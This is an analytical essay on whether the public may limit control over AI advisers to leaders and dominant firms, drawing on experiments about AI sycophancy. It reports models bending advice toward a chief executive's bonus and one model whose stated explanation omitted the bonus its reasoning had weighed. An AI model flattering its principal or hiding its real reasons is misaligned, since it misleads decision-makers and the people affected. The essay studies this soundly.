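# Public-interest grounds for protecting candid advice to governments and dominant firms

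## What candid advice is and who controls an AI adviser

Heads of government and chief executives must decide on far more matters than one person can study, so they depend on advisers such as civil servants, generals, lawyers, bank risk officers and old friends. Advice is candid when the adviser tells the decision-maker what the adviser believes is true and relevant, including what the decision-maker would rather not hear. States protect candid advice through laws and customs, such as the secrecy of cabinet papers and the job security of officials. Leaders now also consult AI systems, mostly large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. The people who run such a system can instruct it, retrain it or replace it. This raises the question of whether the public may limit that control to keep the advice candid, both in governments and in dominant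 firms. A firm is dominant when it has enough market power that customers, suppliers or rivals cannot easily avoid its decisions.

The question of who controls an AI adviser may become pressing quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological change into less than a decade, and that leaders would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper recommends building AI tools for decision-making advice before change speeds up this much. It also predicts that human brains and institutional schedules will stay slow, which would leave a leader less time to check an AI's advice against anyone else's.

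### Candor and what it is not

*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) relays a TIME report that Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, crowds celebrated, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok ingenious. The answer was accurate as far as it went, but that is not evidence of candor, because a flatterer would have given the same reply to a president who was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats. A candid adviser can also be wrong. Candor depends on whether Grok would have answered differently had the facts been unwelcome, and whether it would have raised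 relevant things that Trump did not ask about, such as what might follow the celebrations.

The words "actually assesses" raise a further difficulty when the adviser is a machine, because it is contested whether a language model has beliefs that it could misstate, as a person can. Its candor can still be judged by comparing its outputs. An AI adviser is candid to the extent that its answer stays the same when only the asker's apparent wishes change, and that it leaves out nothing important that it would mention to someone with no stake in the matter.

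A dispute in South Korea in October 2026 shows how hard the comparison is. According to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026), President Lee Jae Myung published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his position on whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, asked Gemini about the issue herself and got a warning that Lee's justification could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused him of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. She may have been right, but two researchers cited by the newspaper point out that chatbots can give different answers even to identical questions. Someone would have to run both wordings many times to find out whether the framing made the difference.

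Lee's post also distinguishes candor from openness to the public. An adviser owes candor to the person who decides, and can give it in private. Advice that a leader publishes may not have been candid.

Nor does candor carry any power to decide. A candid adviser may lose every argument and still have done its job.

Finally, candid advice can be confused with habitual disagreement. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that some chief executives use AI as a devil's advocate, to raise risks that human advisers may be "too polite" to mention. That can be useful, but an adviser that objects to everything is no more informative than one that approves of everything. Suppose that 30% of the plans reaching a minister are bad. If an adviser gives the same verdict on every plan, whether approval or objection, the chance that a given plan is bad stays at 30%. Suppose instead that a candid adviser of middling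 skill objects to 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. Its objection raises the chance that a plan is bad to 77%, and its approval lowers the chance to 9%. If somebody then quietly tones this adviser down so that it objects to only 40% of bad plans, a plan it approves has a 22% chance of being bad. A minister who doesn't know about the change will still believe the chance is 9%.

### Who receives the advice and who controls the adviser

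The principal is the person or body that receives the advice and makes the decision, such as a president, cabinet, chief executive or board. The owner is whoever controls the AI adviser's instructions, training, testing and replacement. The owner is often the principal's own organization, but sometimes it is partly or wholly the supplier that built the model. The public is everyone else affected by the decision.

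The owner and the principal can differ even inside one company. Suppose a chief executive asks the company's AI adviser whether to buy a rival. The chief executive is the principal and the company is the owner, and in practice a technical team writes the adviser's instructions. A month later the board asks the same adviser whether the purchase was sound and whether the chief executive should stay. The board is now the principal, but the technical team still answers to the chief executive.

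When Trump questioned Grok, its supplier held nearly all the control. Trump could only choose his words or stop asking. TIME reported that technology executives were courting him, and a supplier that courts a president has its own reasons to want its product to please him.

Owner control is a bundle of separate powers, and each of them can cost candor in its own way.

| Power | What the owner does | How candor can suffer |
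|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Decides which questions reach the adviser, and in what words | The awkward question never arrives |
| Giving instructions | Writes standing directions that apply to every question | One line about supporting agreed policy can remove the objections |
| Choosing data | Picks the documents and databases that the adviser can draw on | Bad news from other sources stays out |
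| Training | Adjusts the model itself, often by rewarding some answers over others | Rewards for pleasing answers turn into a lasting tendency |
| Testing | Chooses which faults to look for before and during use | Flattery goes unnoticed if nobody looks for it |
| Keeping records | Stores or deletes instructions, questions and answers | Nobody can later establish what the adviser told the principal |
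| Switching off | Suspends the adviser, for one topic or altogether | An unwelcome warning can be the last one |
| Replacing | Moves to another model or supplier | The owner can shop for an agreeable adviser |

Different parties often hold these powers. A ministry that rents a commercial model writes the instructions and picks the documents, while the supplier does most of the training. A law can also limit one power without limiting the others. In October 2026 two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve Trump's reported AI conversations because they might qualify as official records, according to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026). A duty to preserve such conversations would still let a president use any model and ask it anything.

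Records have limits as evidence, though. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, her written answers to a Korean journalist, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) sees no reason to believe that a chatbot's answer came from the source it names. A reader can check whether the source agrees with the answer, but that does not show why the model gave it.

### The human adviser and the machine

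A human adviser who finds the work dishonest can resign and so alert outsiders that something is wrong. Human advisers have reputations to keep with people other than their current boss. Many, such as lawyers, actuaries and engineers, owe duties to a profession that can expel them for telling a client something false. Human advisers also remember what they were asked to do, so if a minister asks one to redo a memo five times, until the minister likes the answer, the adviser can later tell others.

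An AI adviser has none of this. A model may refuse a request, which is the nearest it comes to resigning, but the owner can usually rephrase the request, change the instructions or use another model. The owner can also run the same question twenty times and keep the most convenient answer, and the other nineteen are lost unless somebody stores them. The supplier does have a reputation, but earns it partly by satisfying customers who might not want candor.

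An AI adviser, however, has no career to lose. Human advisers ordinarily hold back because they hope for promotion, fear exclusion from the next meeting or need a reference, which explains why an adviser that is not too polite appeals to BCG's chief executives. In principle, an owner could get blunter advice from a machine than any human adviser would dare to give. But the lack of a career removes only the adviser's own motive to flatter. It doesn't change the owner's or the supplier's motives, and experiments have found sycophancy (advice bent toward what the recipient wants to hear) in models that had nothing to gain by it.

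Some precedents for protecting human advisers therefore apply better than others to AI advisers. Job security, which protects people who fear dismissal, would do little for an AI system that can stay in place for years while its owner edits it every week.

### AI advisers already in use

In 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would also be an advisory member of the boards of all federal entities and government companies. On a government company's board, the adviser's principal is the company's directors, but the government provides the adviser.

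On September 2, 2026 the Cabinet launched a more definite product, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialized AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system also links each new topic to past Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on it. The launch announcement does not mention the 2025 system, so it is unclear whether the new one replaces it or works beside it.

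The official accounts describe actual use since January 2026 only in general terms. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, the prime minister says that AI "now helps design programmes and policies". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* reports that one of the bodies the 2025 system was to advise has added AI to its name. These accounts include no example of a recommendation, let alone one that ministers disliked.

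More is known about control. The Cabinet AI Advisor draws its recommendations from what Dubai Media Office calls "an approved set of inputs and sources", and judges proposals partly by national priorities, which the government sets. Approving sources keeps out rumor and planted documents, but it also prevents unwelcome reports from outside the set from reaching ministers through the Advisor. In November the Cabinet adopted a strategy for agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that aims to keep at least 90% of such models and systems within secure government infrastructure, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). In this case, the adviser's principal and owner are nearly the same people.

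The distinction between advising and deciding is also becoming less clear in the Emirates. At the September meeting, the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. Emirati specialists in a government training program insisted that ministers' judgment would remain. But one of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, said in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) that AI's growing role requires clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

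In the United States, AI tools have spread among rank-and-file government employees. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, says its agreements with AI companies have widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The Pentagon opened ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*), and its AI platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). At the government's personnel agency, every employee has six AI tools and more than 70% actively use at least one. MeriTalk's *OPM Gives Every Employee Access to 6 AI Tools Through OneGov* quotes the agency's chief information officer as saying he wants vendors to "compete for our business every day". Being able to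 switch vendors is the mildest form of the power to replace an adviser. It rewards better tools, and it will also reward more agreeable ones if users prefer them.

These figures count staff, most of whom never advise a president, but they matter because staff write the papers that leaders read. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) found that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister had used no chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, whereas Kendall's predecessor had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. But a government spokesperson said that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct. A minister can therefore take AI advice without opening a chatbot or knowing what instructions it was given.

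The evidence on executives' use of AI comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it, so the numbers are probably too high. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, and found that more than half use AI at least selectively to inform strategic decisions, though most still use it mainly for research and similar support. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of executives said they defer to AI's reasoning over their own insights. If even half that share do so, the instructions an AI's owner writes for it matter a great deal.

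### From the ruler's concern to the public's

For much of the history of political thought, good counsel was the ruler's own business. In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli advises a prince to choose a few wise men, allow only them to tell him the truth, and only about what he asks, and then decide for himself. The prince should question them widely and show anger if anyone holds back. Machiavelli's reasons are prudential, since a prince who lets everyone speak freely loses respect and one who hears only flatterers comes to ruin. He concludes that good advice depends on the wisdom of the prince who seeks it, and he gives nobody else a claim to it.

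In chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that counsel, unlike command, aims at the benefit of the person who receives it, so nobody can claim a right to be another's counselor. His first condition for a good counselor is that the counselor's interests do not conflict with those of the person advised. Applied to AI, this is an argument for owner control, since a ruler who can shape the adviser can remove the conflict. The argument works only if what the ruler wants to hear is also what serves the ruler, and Hobbes knew that it often is not. His sovereign has a duty to keep the people safe but answers for it to God alone.

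The later idea is that the public also has a stake in the advice. In Britain, the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 called for permanent officials independent enough to advise and even influence the ministers set over them. In the United States, the Supreme Court treated candid advice to presidents as a public interest in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). Bryson applies a similar idea to leaders who consult AI, arguing that the more important their decisions are, the more they need a network around them that holds their power to account. None of this yet justifies an override, meaning a legal limit on owner control that the state imposes for the public's sake against the owner's wishes, because a stake in good advice does not by itself give the public a right to interfere with someone else's adviser.

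Three grounds might bridge that gap. The first is harm to third parties, since people harmed by someone else's badly advised decision have a claim to some protection against bad advice. The second is democratic accountability. Those who hold public power must answer to citizens for its use, and they cannot do so properly if their own adviser has kept them uninformed. The third is systemic importance, because the failure of some institutions would disrupt many others that depend on them.

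The public-interest grounds can justify an override only if candor fails when powerful owners are left to themselves, so the case for one must first show that it does. Each ground then needs separate testing, since one may apply to governments and another only to certain firms. The grounds that survive must outweigh the reasons for letting governments and firms choose and control their own advisers. If they do, the remaining questions are which of the owner's powers to limit and whom to trust with enforcing the limit.

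## Showing that powerful owners will not get candid advice unaided

Powerful owners have reason to want candid advice. A president who starts a war on bad advice may lose the war and then the office, and a chief executive who buys the wrong rival may lose the job. The owner of an AI adviser also has a better means of getting candor than a prince had with a courtier, because the owner can rewrite the adviser. This is a respectable argument that owners can get candid advice unaided, but it fails if they reward agreement without meaning to, if they can't tell whether advice is candid, or if AI advisers favor their superiors without being asked. Economists have studied such failures in human advisers since at least the 1990s, and researchers looked for them in AI in several experiments published in 2026.

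### Advisers judged against the boss's opinion

A firm can create yes-men without meaning to, as the economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A superior often can't check advice against the truth in time to base pay or promotion on it, but can always compare it with his or her own opinion. In a later survey of incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) explains why superiors judge complex jobs this way. Contracts can rarely cover every part of such a job, and rewarding only some parts draws effort away from the rest. The same problem applies to advising a head of government, which is a very complex job.

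Judging an adviser against one's own opinion can be reasonable. Suppose a minister must decide whether a new rail line will attract enough passengers, and yes and no are equally likely. The minister's hunch is right 70% of the time. An adviser who studies the question is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the adviser reports honestly, they will agree 62% of the time, whereas an adviser who guesses will agree with the minister only 50% of the time, so rewarding agreement gives the adviser a reason to study the question rather than guess.

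An adviser who learns the minister's hunch before reporting can match it every time by repeating it, without studying the question. The minister then loses the second opinion without noticing. Agreement from an honest adviser raises the chance that the minister is right from 70% to 90%, while agreement from a yes-man leaves it at 70%.

In Prendergast's model, a worker has only a rough idea of what the supervisor thinks and shades the report toward it. Stronger rewards make the worker try harder but also shade the report more. A firm that values honesty may therefore do best to drop incentive pay, which is one possible reason governments pay senior officials a fixed salary. Prendergast also expects yes-men to make decisions more centralized, since a boss has less reason to delegate to people who only repeat the boss's opinion.

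Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can make the worker both study the question and report truthfully. If they are right, yes-men come from badly designed rewards, and an owner who cares enough can avoid them. But somebody has to want such a contract and keep to it, and few people can hold a president to one.

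An AI adviser draws no pay, but training that rewards it according to people's ratings gives it a similar incentive to agree with them, because people rate an answer partly by whether they agree with it. The model can also usually infer the user's opinion from the question, the earlier conversation and the owner's documents. According to TechTarget, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively sycophantic, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. OpenAI had not intended to produce flattery, and neither does the firm Prendergast describes.

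### Plans that usually succeed

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the economist Scott Page found a type of decision for which events take far too long to expose a yes-man. Their paper *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026) defines a rational sycophant as an adviser who supports actions while expecting them to do harm, even though the rewards for good advice and the punishments for bad advice are equal in size. Such advisers appear when a plan usually turns out well but does harm on average, meaning that its outcomes have a positive median and a negative mean.

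A plan with a 95% chance of gaining $1 billion and a 5% chance of losing $40 billion loses $1.05 billion on average (0.95 − 2), so a leader should reject it. But suppose the leader gives an adviser one point when a plan the adviser backed succeeds and takes one point away when it fails. Backing this plan then earns the adviser 0.90 points on average (0.95 − 0.05). An adviser who cares only about the score will back it every time, even with no wish to flatter and no sign that the leader dislikes bad news.

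Experience corrects this slowly. Ten such plans in a row pass without a disaster 60% of the time, although ten plans lose 10.5 points on average. If a leader starts out thinking an adviser is equally likely to back plans of this kind or plans that never fail, then after ten straight successes the leader should still put the chance of the dangerous kind at 37%. Many leaders would have promoted the adviser by then. Scoring advisers by the size of each result would solve the problem in principle, because an adviser would then lose 1.05 points on average by backing such a plan. In practice, a leader can dismiss an adviser after a failure but can't impose a loss forty times as large as the reward for a success.

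It is less clear how often real advisers reason this way. Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026) lists the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Vietnam War and General Motors' flawed ignition switch among the cases that Axelrod and Page discuss. Their model shows that supporting these decisions may have been rational given the advisers' incentives, but it can't show that the advisers privately expected harm. Axelrod also says that the current presidents of Russia and the United States reward advisers who agree with them and punish those who don't, and that this probably contributed to their unwarranted optimism about attacking Ukraine and Iran. This is his informed judgment about two leaders rather than a result of the model, but if it is correct, these leaders do not want candor enough to tolerate disagreement.

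Axelrod and Page recommend that leaders judge advisers by the depth and coherence of their reasoning and adopt formal procedures that include worst cases. They admit that leaders find it very hard not to reward advice that turns out well.

Some of this is easier with an AI adviser, because the owner can ask it for the probability of disaster in thousands of past decisions and score the answers, while a human adviser might face ten comparable decisions in a career. Other parts are harder. If the owner retrains the adviser after each plan according to whether the plan worked, the retraining will favor approval nineteen times out of twenty. The coherence of an adviser's reasoning is also a weaker check on a language model, which can quickly write a coherent case for almost anything.

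### An adviser that reports to the chief executive

Both theories need someone to hand out rewards. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) looked for structural sycophancy, their term for advice bent toward a superior's interests by the reporting relationship alone, without any request or feedback.

In each trial a model read the same kind of file on a fictional maker of industrial cleaning chemicals. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income for the year reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to beat that target by $40,000 in half of the trials and to miss it by $30,000 in the other half. The model then recommended how much to spend on a research program, a marketing campaign or a new mixing system. Cutting research or marketing would raise the year's operating income enough to secure the bonus. The mixing system served as a placebo, because accountants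 spread the cost of equipment over later years and cutting that spending would not secure the bonus. The instructions told every model to be objective and to consider long-term value. Two sentences in the instructions varied to tell the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and the request named the same recipient.

So and Imas ran 5,757 trials on eight models from eight companies in April 2026. In July they ran a smaller follow-up on four of the models. All four reported to the chief executive, and the researchers varied only who would benefit from reaching the target. The table shows how much more of the research or marketing budget the models recommended cutting when the company was about to miss the target than when it was about to clear it.

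| Experiment | Condition | Extra cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| April, eight models | Reports to the chief executive | +8.1 |
| April, eight models | Reports to the board | +3.5 |
| April, eight models | Reports to an outside auditor | +4.3 |
| July, four models | Bonus goes to the chief executive | +12.2 |
| July, four models | Bonus goes to another executive | +4.2 |
| July, four models | No bonus, but the company would miss its published forecast | +13.6 |

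A firm that is short of income may have good reasons to spend less, so the extra cut of 8.1 points does not by itself measure disloyalty to the company. The auditor's adviser saw the same shortfall but had no tie to the chief executive, and its extra cut was 4.3 points. The difference attributable to the reporting relationship is therefore 3.8 points. That difference is statistically weak, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to +8.6. Its p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the reporting line made no difference, is 0.065 counting only gaps in the predicted direction and 0.129 counting gaps in both. Comparing the chief executive's adviser with the board's and the auditor's together gives a gap of 4.2 points, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.055 respectively. Taken alone, the April experiment suggests but does not establish structural sycophancy.

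As expected, in the placebo test, where the decision concerned the mixing system, the shortfall had no detectable effect on the recommendation, whoever the adviser reported to. The models therefore recommended cuts where these would help meet the target, rather than simply becoming more cautious in response to a shortfall. Even in reports to the auditor, 41% of the explanations mentioned the bonus when it was at risk.

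The July follow-up is better evidence, because it kept the adviser's superior the same and changed only who would receive the bonus. The models cut 8.0 points more for their own superior's bonus than for a colleague's, with a 90% interval from 2.6 to 13.4, and the difference was in the same direction for all four models. Missing a published forecast can hurt a company, so part of the cut in the table's last row may be sound business. But the models gave their superior's private bonus about as much weight as the company's published forecast, when an objective adviser would have given the bonus no weight.

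Some models recommended spending $45,000 on the $75,000 research program, which would free exactly the $30,000 the company was short. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended $45,000 in 30 of 320 trials when the bonus was at risk, and never when it was safe. Models that reported to the auditor recommended it in 13 of 320 trials when the bonus was at risk.

In one trial, the model wrote in its recorded reasoning that ending the program would secure the bonus, but that the bonus "should not be the primary driver". Its explanation to the chief executive recommended ending the program because of the departure of its lead chemist and pressure on margins, and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas warn that a short explanation can omit things for innocent reasons. Whatever the reason here, a board member who saw only that explanation would have taken it for ordinary business advice.

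A further follow-up stated how much future value the company would forfeit by ending the program. The gap between the chief executive's adviser and the auditor's grew to 7.8 points, mostly because the auditor's adviser cut 6.9 points less when the bonus was at risk. The chief executive's adviser cut only 0.9 points more. These figures exclude one model, DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas left out after it moved sharply in the opposite direction. Including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points. Stating the loss seems to have removed most of the tilt toward the bonus, at least on average.

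Five of the eight models cut between 9.5 and 18.8 points more for a chief executive whose bonus was at risk. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such effect in April, although o4-mini did favor its superior over a colleague in July. After pilot runs, So and Imas chose the eight to include both responsive and unresponsive models, so the result is weak evidence of what share of models on the market would behave this way.

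The models were also old and mostly small by the end of 2026. The version of o4-mini dated from April 2025. Several of the others were their makers' cheaper models, and the Chinese models ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen 3 use only about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time. A government buying an adviser in December 2026 would get a far more capable model. That could help if stronger models follow the instruction to be objective more faithfully, or hurt if they are better at working out what a superior wants. So and Imas also did not test human advisers on the same files, and a finance director whose boss stood to lose $250,000 might have cut more than any of the models did.

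### How easily a willing owner can fix it

So and Imas also tried to remove the effect by adding to the chief executive's instructions. Telling the models that an outside auditor would review the recommendation did not help, nor did telling them to consider all stakeholders. Asking them to state any conflicts of interest first may have helped somewhat, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. But when the instructions identified the $250,000 bonus as a conflict of interest that must not influence the recommendation, the extra cut fell from 9.7 points to 1.9.

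Defenders of owner control can point out that three sentences removed about four-fifths of the problem, at no cost and without a law. But whoever wrote those sentences had to know about the bonus, see that it mattered to this decision and be willing to say so in writing. A technical team that answers to the chief executive will find it easier to write a general appeal to fairness, and such appeals did little. A chief executive who wants candid advice can therefore remove most of the bias, but one who never thinks about it will get advice that favors the bonus and reads as objective.

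### Whether flattery changes decisions

Distorted advice matters to the public only if leaders act on it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people do act on flattery in their private lives. They first compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers, and the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The gap was starkest in 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

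Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many participants described flattering chatbots as objective or fair. In another experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

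Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because users like it. However, they compared a flattering chatbot only with a disapproving one, not with a neutral one or with no chatbot at all, so they could not say whether people who consult a flattering AI make worse decisions than people who consult nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included that missing group, and their results point the other way. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing, forecasting a company's earnings, sharing money with a stranger and judging a public policy. Most of the decisions had real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided alone, and in others they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or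 GPT-5.2 before deciding.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, and was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Participants who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone, which is about a fifth of the distance between them. Their errors also shrank in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked, and this information influenced them more than the flattery did.

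Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt that the market will make chatbots more sycophantic. Participants found a chatbot that flattered more than usual a little less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. About two-thirds of the 54 other models checked were less sycophantic than the study's ordinary chatbot, and models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward more sycophancy. These results are consistent with the findings of Cheng and colleagues if people prefer mild flattery to disapproval but find heavy flattery tiresome.

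The two studies also looked at different kinds of decision, and a quarrel with a friend threatens a person's self-image more than a forecasting problem does. There is evidence of harm outside quarrels. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a sycophantic AI gives answers biased toward what the user already believes. Conlon and Schwardmann read their results as showing that AI use can worsen confirmation bias in a classic puzzle, in which people try to discover a hidden rule and tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. Still, the experiment with 30 tasks is the broadest evidence there is for ordinary users and ordinary decisions. It should lower anyone's confidence that commercial chatbots corrupt judgment, which makes their ordinary sycophancy a poor basis for an override.

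### Leaders who control the adviser

Participants in that experiment could not change the chatbot, but the researchers made a second version by adding one sentence to its instructions, which told it to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The share of arguments on the participant's side rose from 62% to 77%, and the chatbot's pull away from participants' initial leanings almost disappeared. This version seems to have reduced errors less than the ordinary one, and it raised participants' certainty in their answers more. A leader's staff can write such a sentence in a minute, and may think of it as asking the adviser to be supportive.

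Participants disliked the more flattering version only very slightly, which is weak evidence that leaders would not ask for it. Participants also had a bonus that depended on many of their answers, whereas the person who writes a leader's instructions may gain more from a contented boss than from a well-informed one. The leader never sees the version without the sentence, and so cannot compare the two.

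A leader's decisions also differ from the experimental tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved, and both are involved when a president has publicly promised a war or a wall. Their averages are also of little use for judging the plans that Axelrod and Page describe, where an adviser may help nineteen times and then miss a disaster.

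TechTarget argues that senior executives are especially vulnerable to sycophantic AI because their staff rarely disagree with them. That same lack of disagreement could make an unaltered chatbot more valuable to leaders than to anyone else. If nobody in cabinet will mention the case against a plan, a chatbot that devotes 38% of its arguments to that case is a large improvement.

How much a powerful owner loses therefore depends mostly on what the owner does to the adviser. A leader who uses an unmodified commercial model may get better advice than courtiers offer. But if the leader's staff tune the model, choose its documents and place it in a reporting line, the advice will probably be worse than the unmodified model's, and the leader has no easy way to notice. None of these experiments tested an adviser used by a serving president or chief executive, so the case against any particular owner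 requires a test of that owner's adviser.

### How to test one adviser

So and Imas suggest a practical screen: keep the task fixed, change only whether the superior has an interest in the answer, and measure how much the recommendation changes. Suppose a transport minister's AI adviser must say whether to close a loss-making rail line. In one version of the file, the line runs through the minister's constituency, and in the other it runs through a colleague's. Passenger numbers, costs and alternatives are identical. The tester runs each version many times in separate sessions, using the minister's model, instructions and documents, and compares how often the adviser recommends closure.

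For two rates near 50%, the number of trials needed in each version is roughly

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the gap the tester wants to detect. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. For a gap of 4 points, d is 0.04 and n comes to about 2,450. A gap of that size means that about four recommendations in every hundred depend on whose interest is at stake.

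Sometimes a tester can't vary the superior's interest without also changing something that should affect the advice. A company's shortfall, for example, threatens the chief executive's bonus but is also a fact about the company. The tester then needs the comparison that So and Imas used, in which one adviser reports to the interested superior and an otherwise identical one reports to somebody neutral. This measures a difference between two differences, which carries the random error of four averages instead of two. The same precision therefore takes about 4,900 trials in each of the four cells, or nearly 20,000 in all.

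So and Imas ran about 640 trials per cell across eight models. Judging from the width of their confidence interval, an experiment of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, which is why their estimate of a 3.8-point gap was so uncertain. Their models recommended dollar amounts, which in this case varied less than yes-or-no answers would have. With such amounts, about 1,900 trials per cell would probably be enough to detect a 4-point gap.

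A ministry or a large company could easily afford 20,000 trials. In a later check of their scoring, So and Imas paid 41 cents for 1,509 short calls to a cheap model. Even at a thousand times that price per call, 20,000 trials would cost about $5,000.

The tester should spread the trials over many decisions, because even five thousand runs of the rail line case would show little about how the adviser handles fuel taxes or military bases. The minister's interest should favor acting in some decisions and doing nothing in others. Otherwise, an adviser that is merely cautious could look loyal or disloyal by accident. Some decisions should leave the minister's interest untouched, as the mixing system did. The tester should also count omissions, meaning facts that the adviser mentions only when the superior has no stake. The files should look like the ministry's real ones, because a capable model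 may recognize an artificial file as a test and behave better than usual.

A pass applies only to the version tested, whoever runs the test. The owner can change the instructions afterwards, much as bank managers have altered risk models when they disliked the results, and would have to repeat the test after every such change.

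## Testing the claim from costs that fall on others

A collector who overpays for a painting because an AI adviser flattered his taste has harmed only himself, so nobody else can demand that he get better advice. But when governments or dominant firms make bad decisions, much of the loss falls on other people as an externalized cost. A decision-maker who bears a tenth of a loss will tend to undervalue advice that could prevent it, and so spend too little on it or give it up too easily for the comfort of agreement. The people who bear the other nine-tenths could then insist on candor to protect themselves.

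The argument is partly right, but it assumes that better-informed decision-makers do less harm to others, which is often false.

### When a warning changes the decision

Suppose a plan would gain its principal an amount G but has a probability p of causing a loss L, of which the principal bears a share s. A principal that cares only about its own gains and losses goes ahead if

G > s × p × L

Society as a whole, which counts the principal's gain and everyone's losses, wants the plan only if

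G > p × L

If G is $10 million, L is $1 billion and s is 0.1, society should reject the plan when the risk exceeds 1%, but the principal will reject it only when the risk exceeds 10%.

Suppose the true risk is 20%, but soothing advisers have persuaded the principal that it is 2%. A candid warning stops the plan, which saves the principal $10 million on average (20 − 10) and society $190 million (200 − 10). The argument for a public claim holds in this case because the principal would pay at most $10 million for the warning. If reliable advice cost $30 million, the principal would not buy it, even though it would save society $190 million.

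Now suppose the true risk is 5%. The warning changes nothing, because the principal expects to lose only $5 million and still expects a net gain. Society loses $40 million on average.

Finally, suppose the true risk is 5%, but the principal wrongly fears it is 12% and would drop the plan if left alone. A candid adviser corrects the mistake, and the plan goes ahead. The principal gains $5 million and society loses $40 million, so the public would have been better off with a less competent adviser.

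Candor therefore cures mistakes but not a willingness to harm others knowingly, and it can make the harm more efficient.

Whether candor helps the public on balance depends largely on what the principal would do without it. If the principal would go ahead anyway, candor can only stop plans, and every plan it stops is bad for society too. If the principal would hold back, candor can only lead the principal to approve plans. A plan with a 0.5% risk gains society $5 million on average, but one with a 5% risk loses $40 million, so candor then does good on balance only if it leads to more than eight of the safer plans for each of the riskier ones. The public therefore has most to gain from candor when advisers would otherwise encourage a leader who is already inclined to act, as the rational sycophants of Axelrod and Page do.

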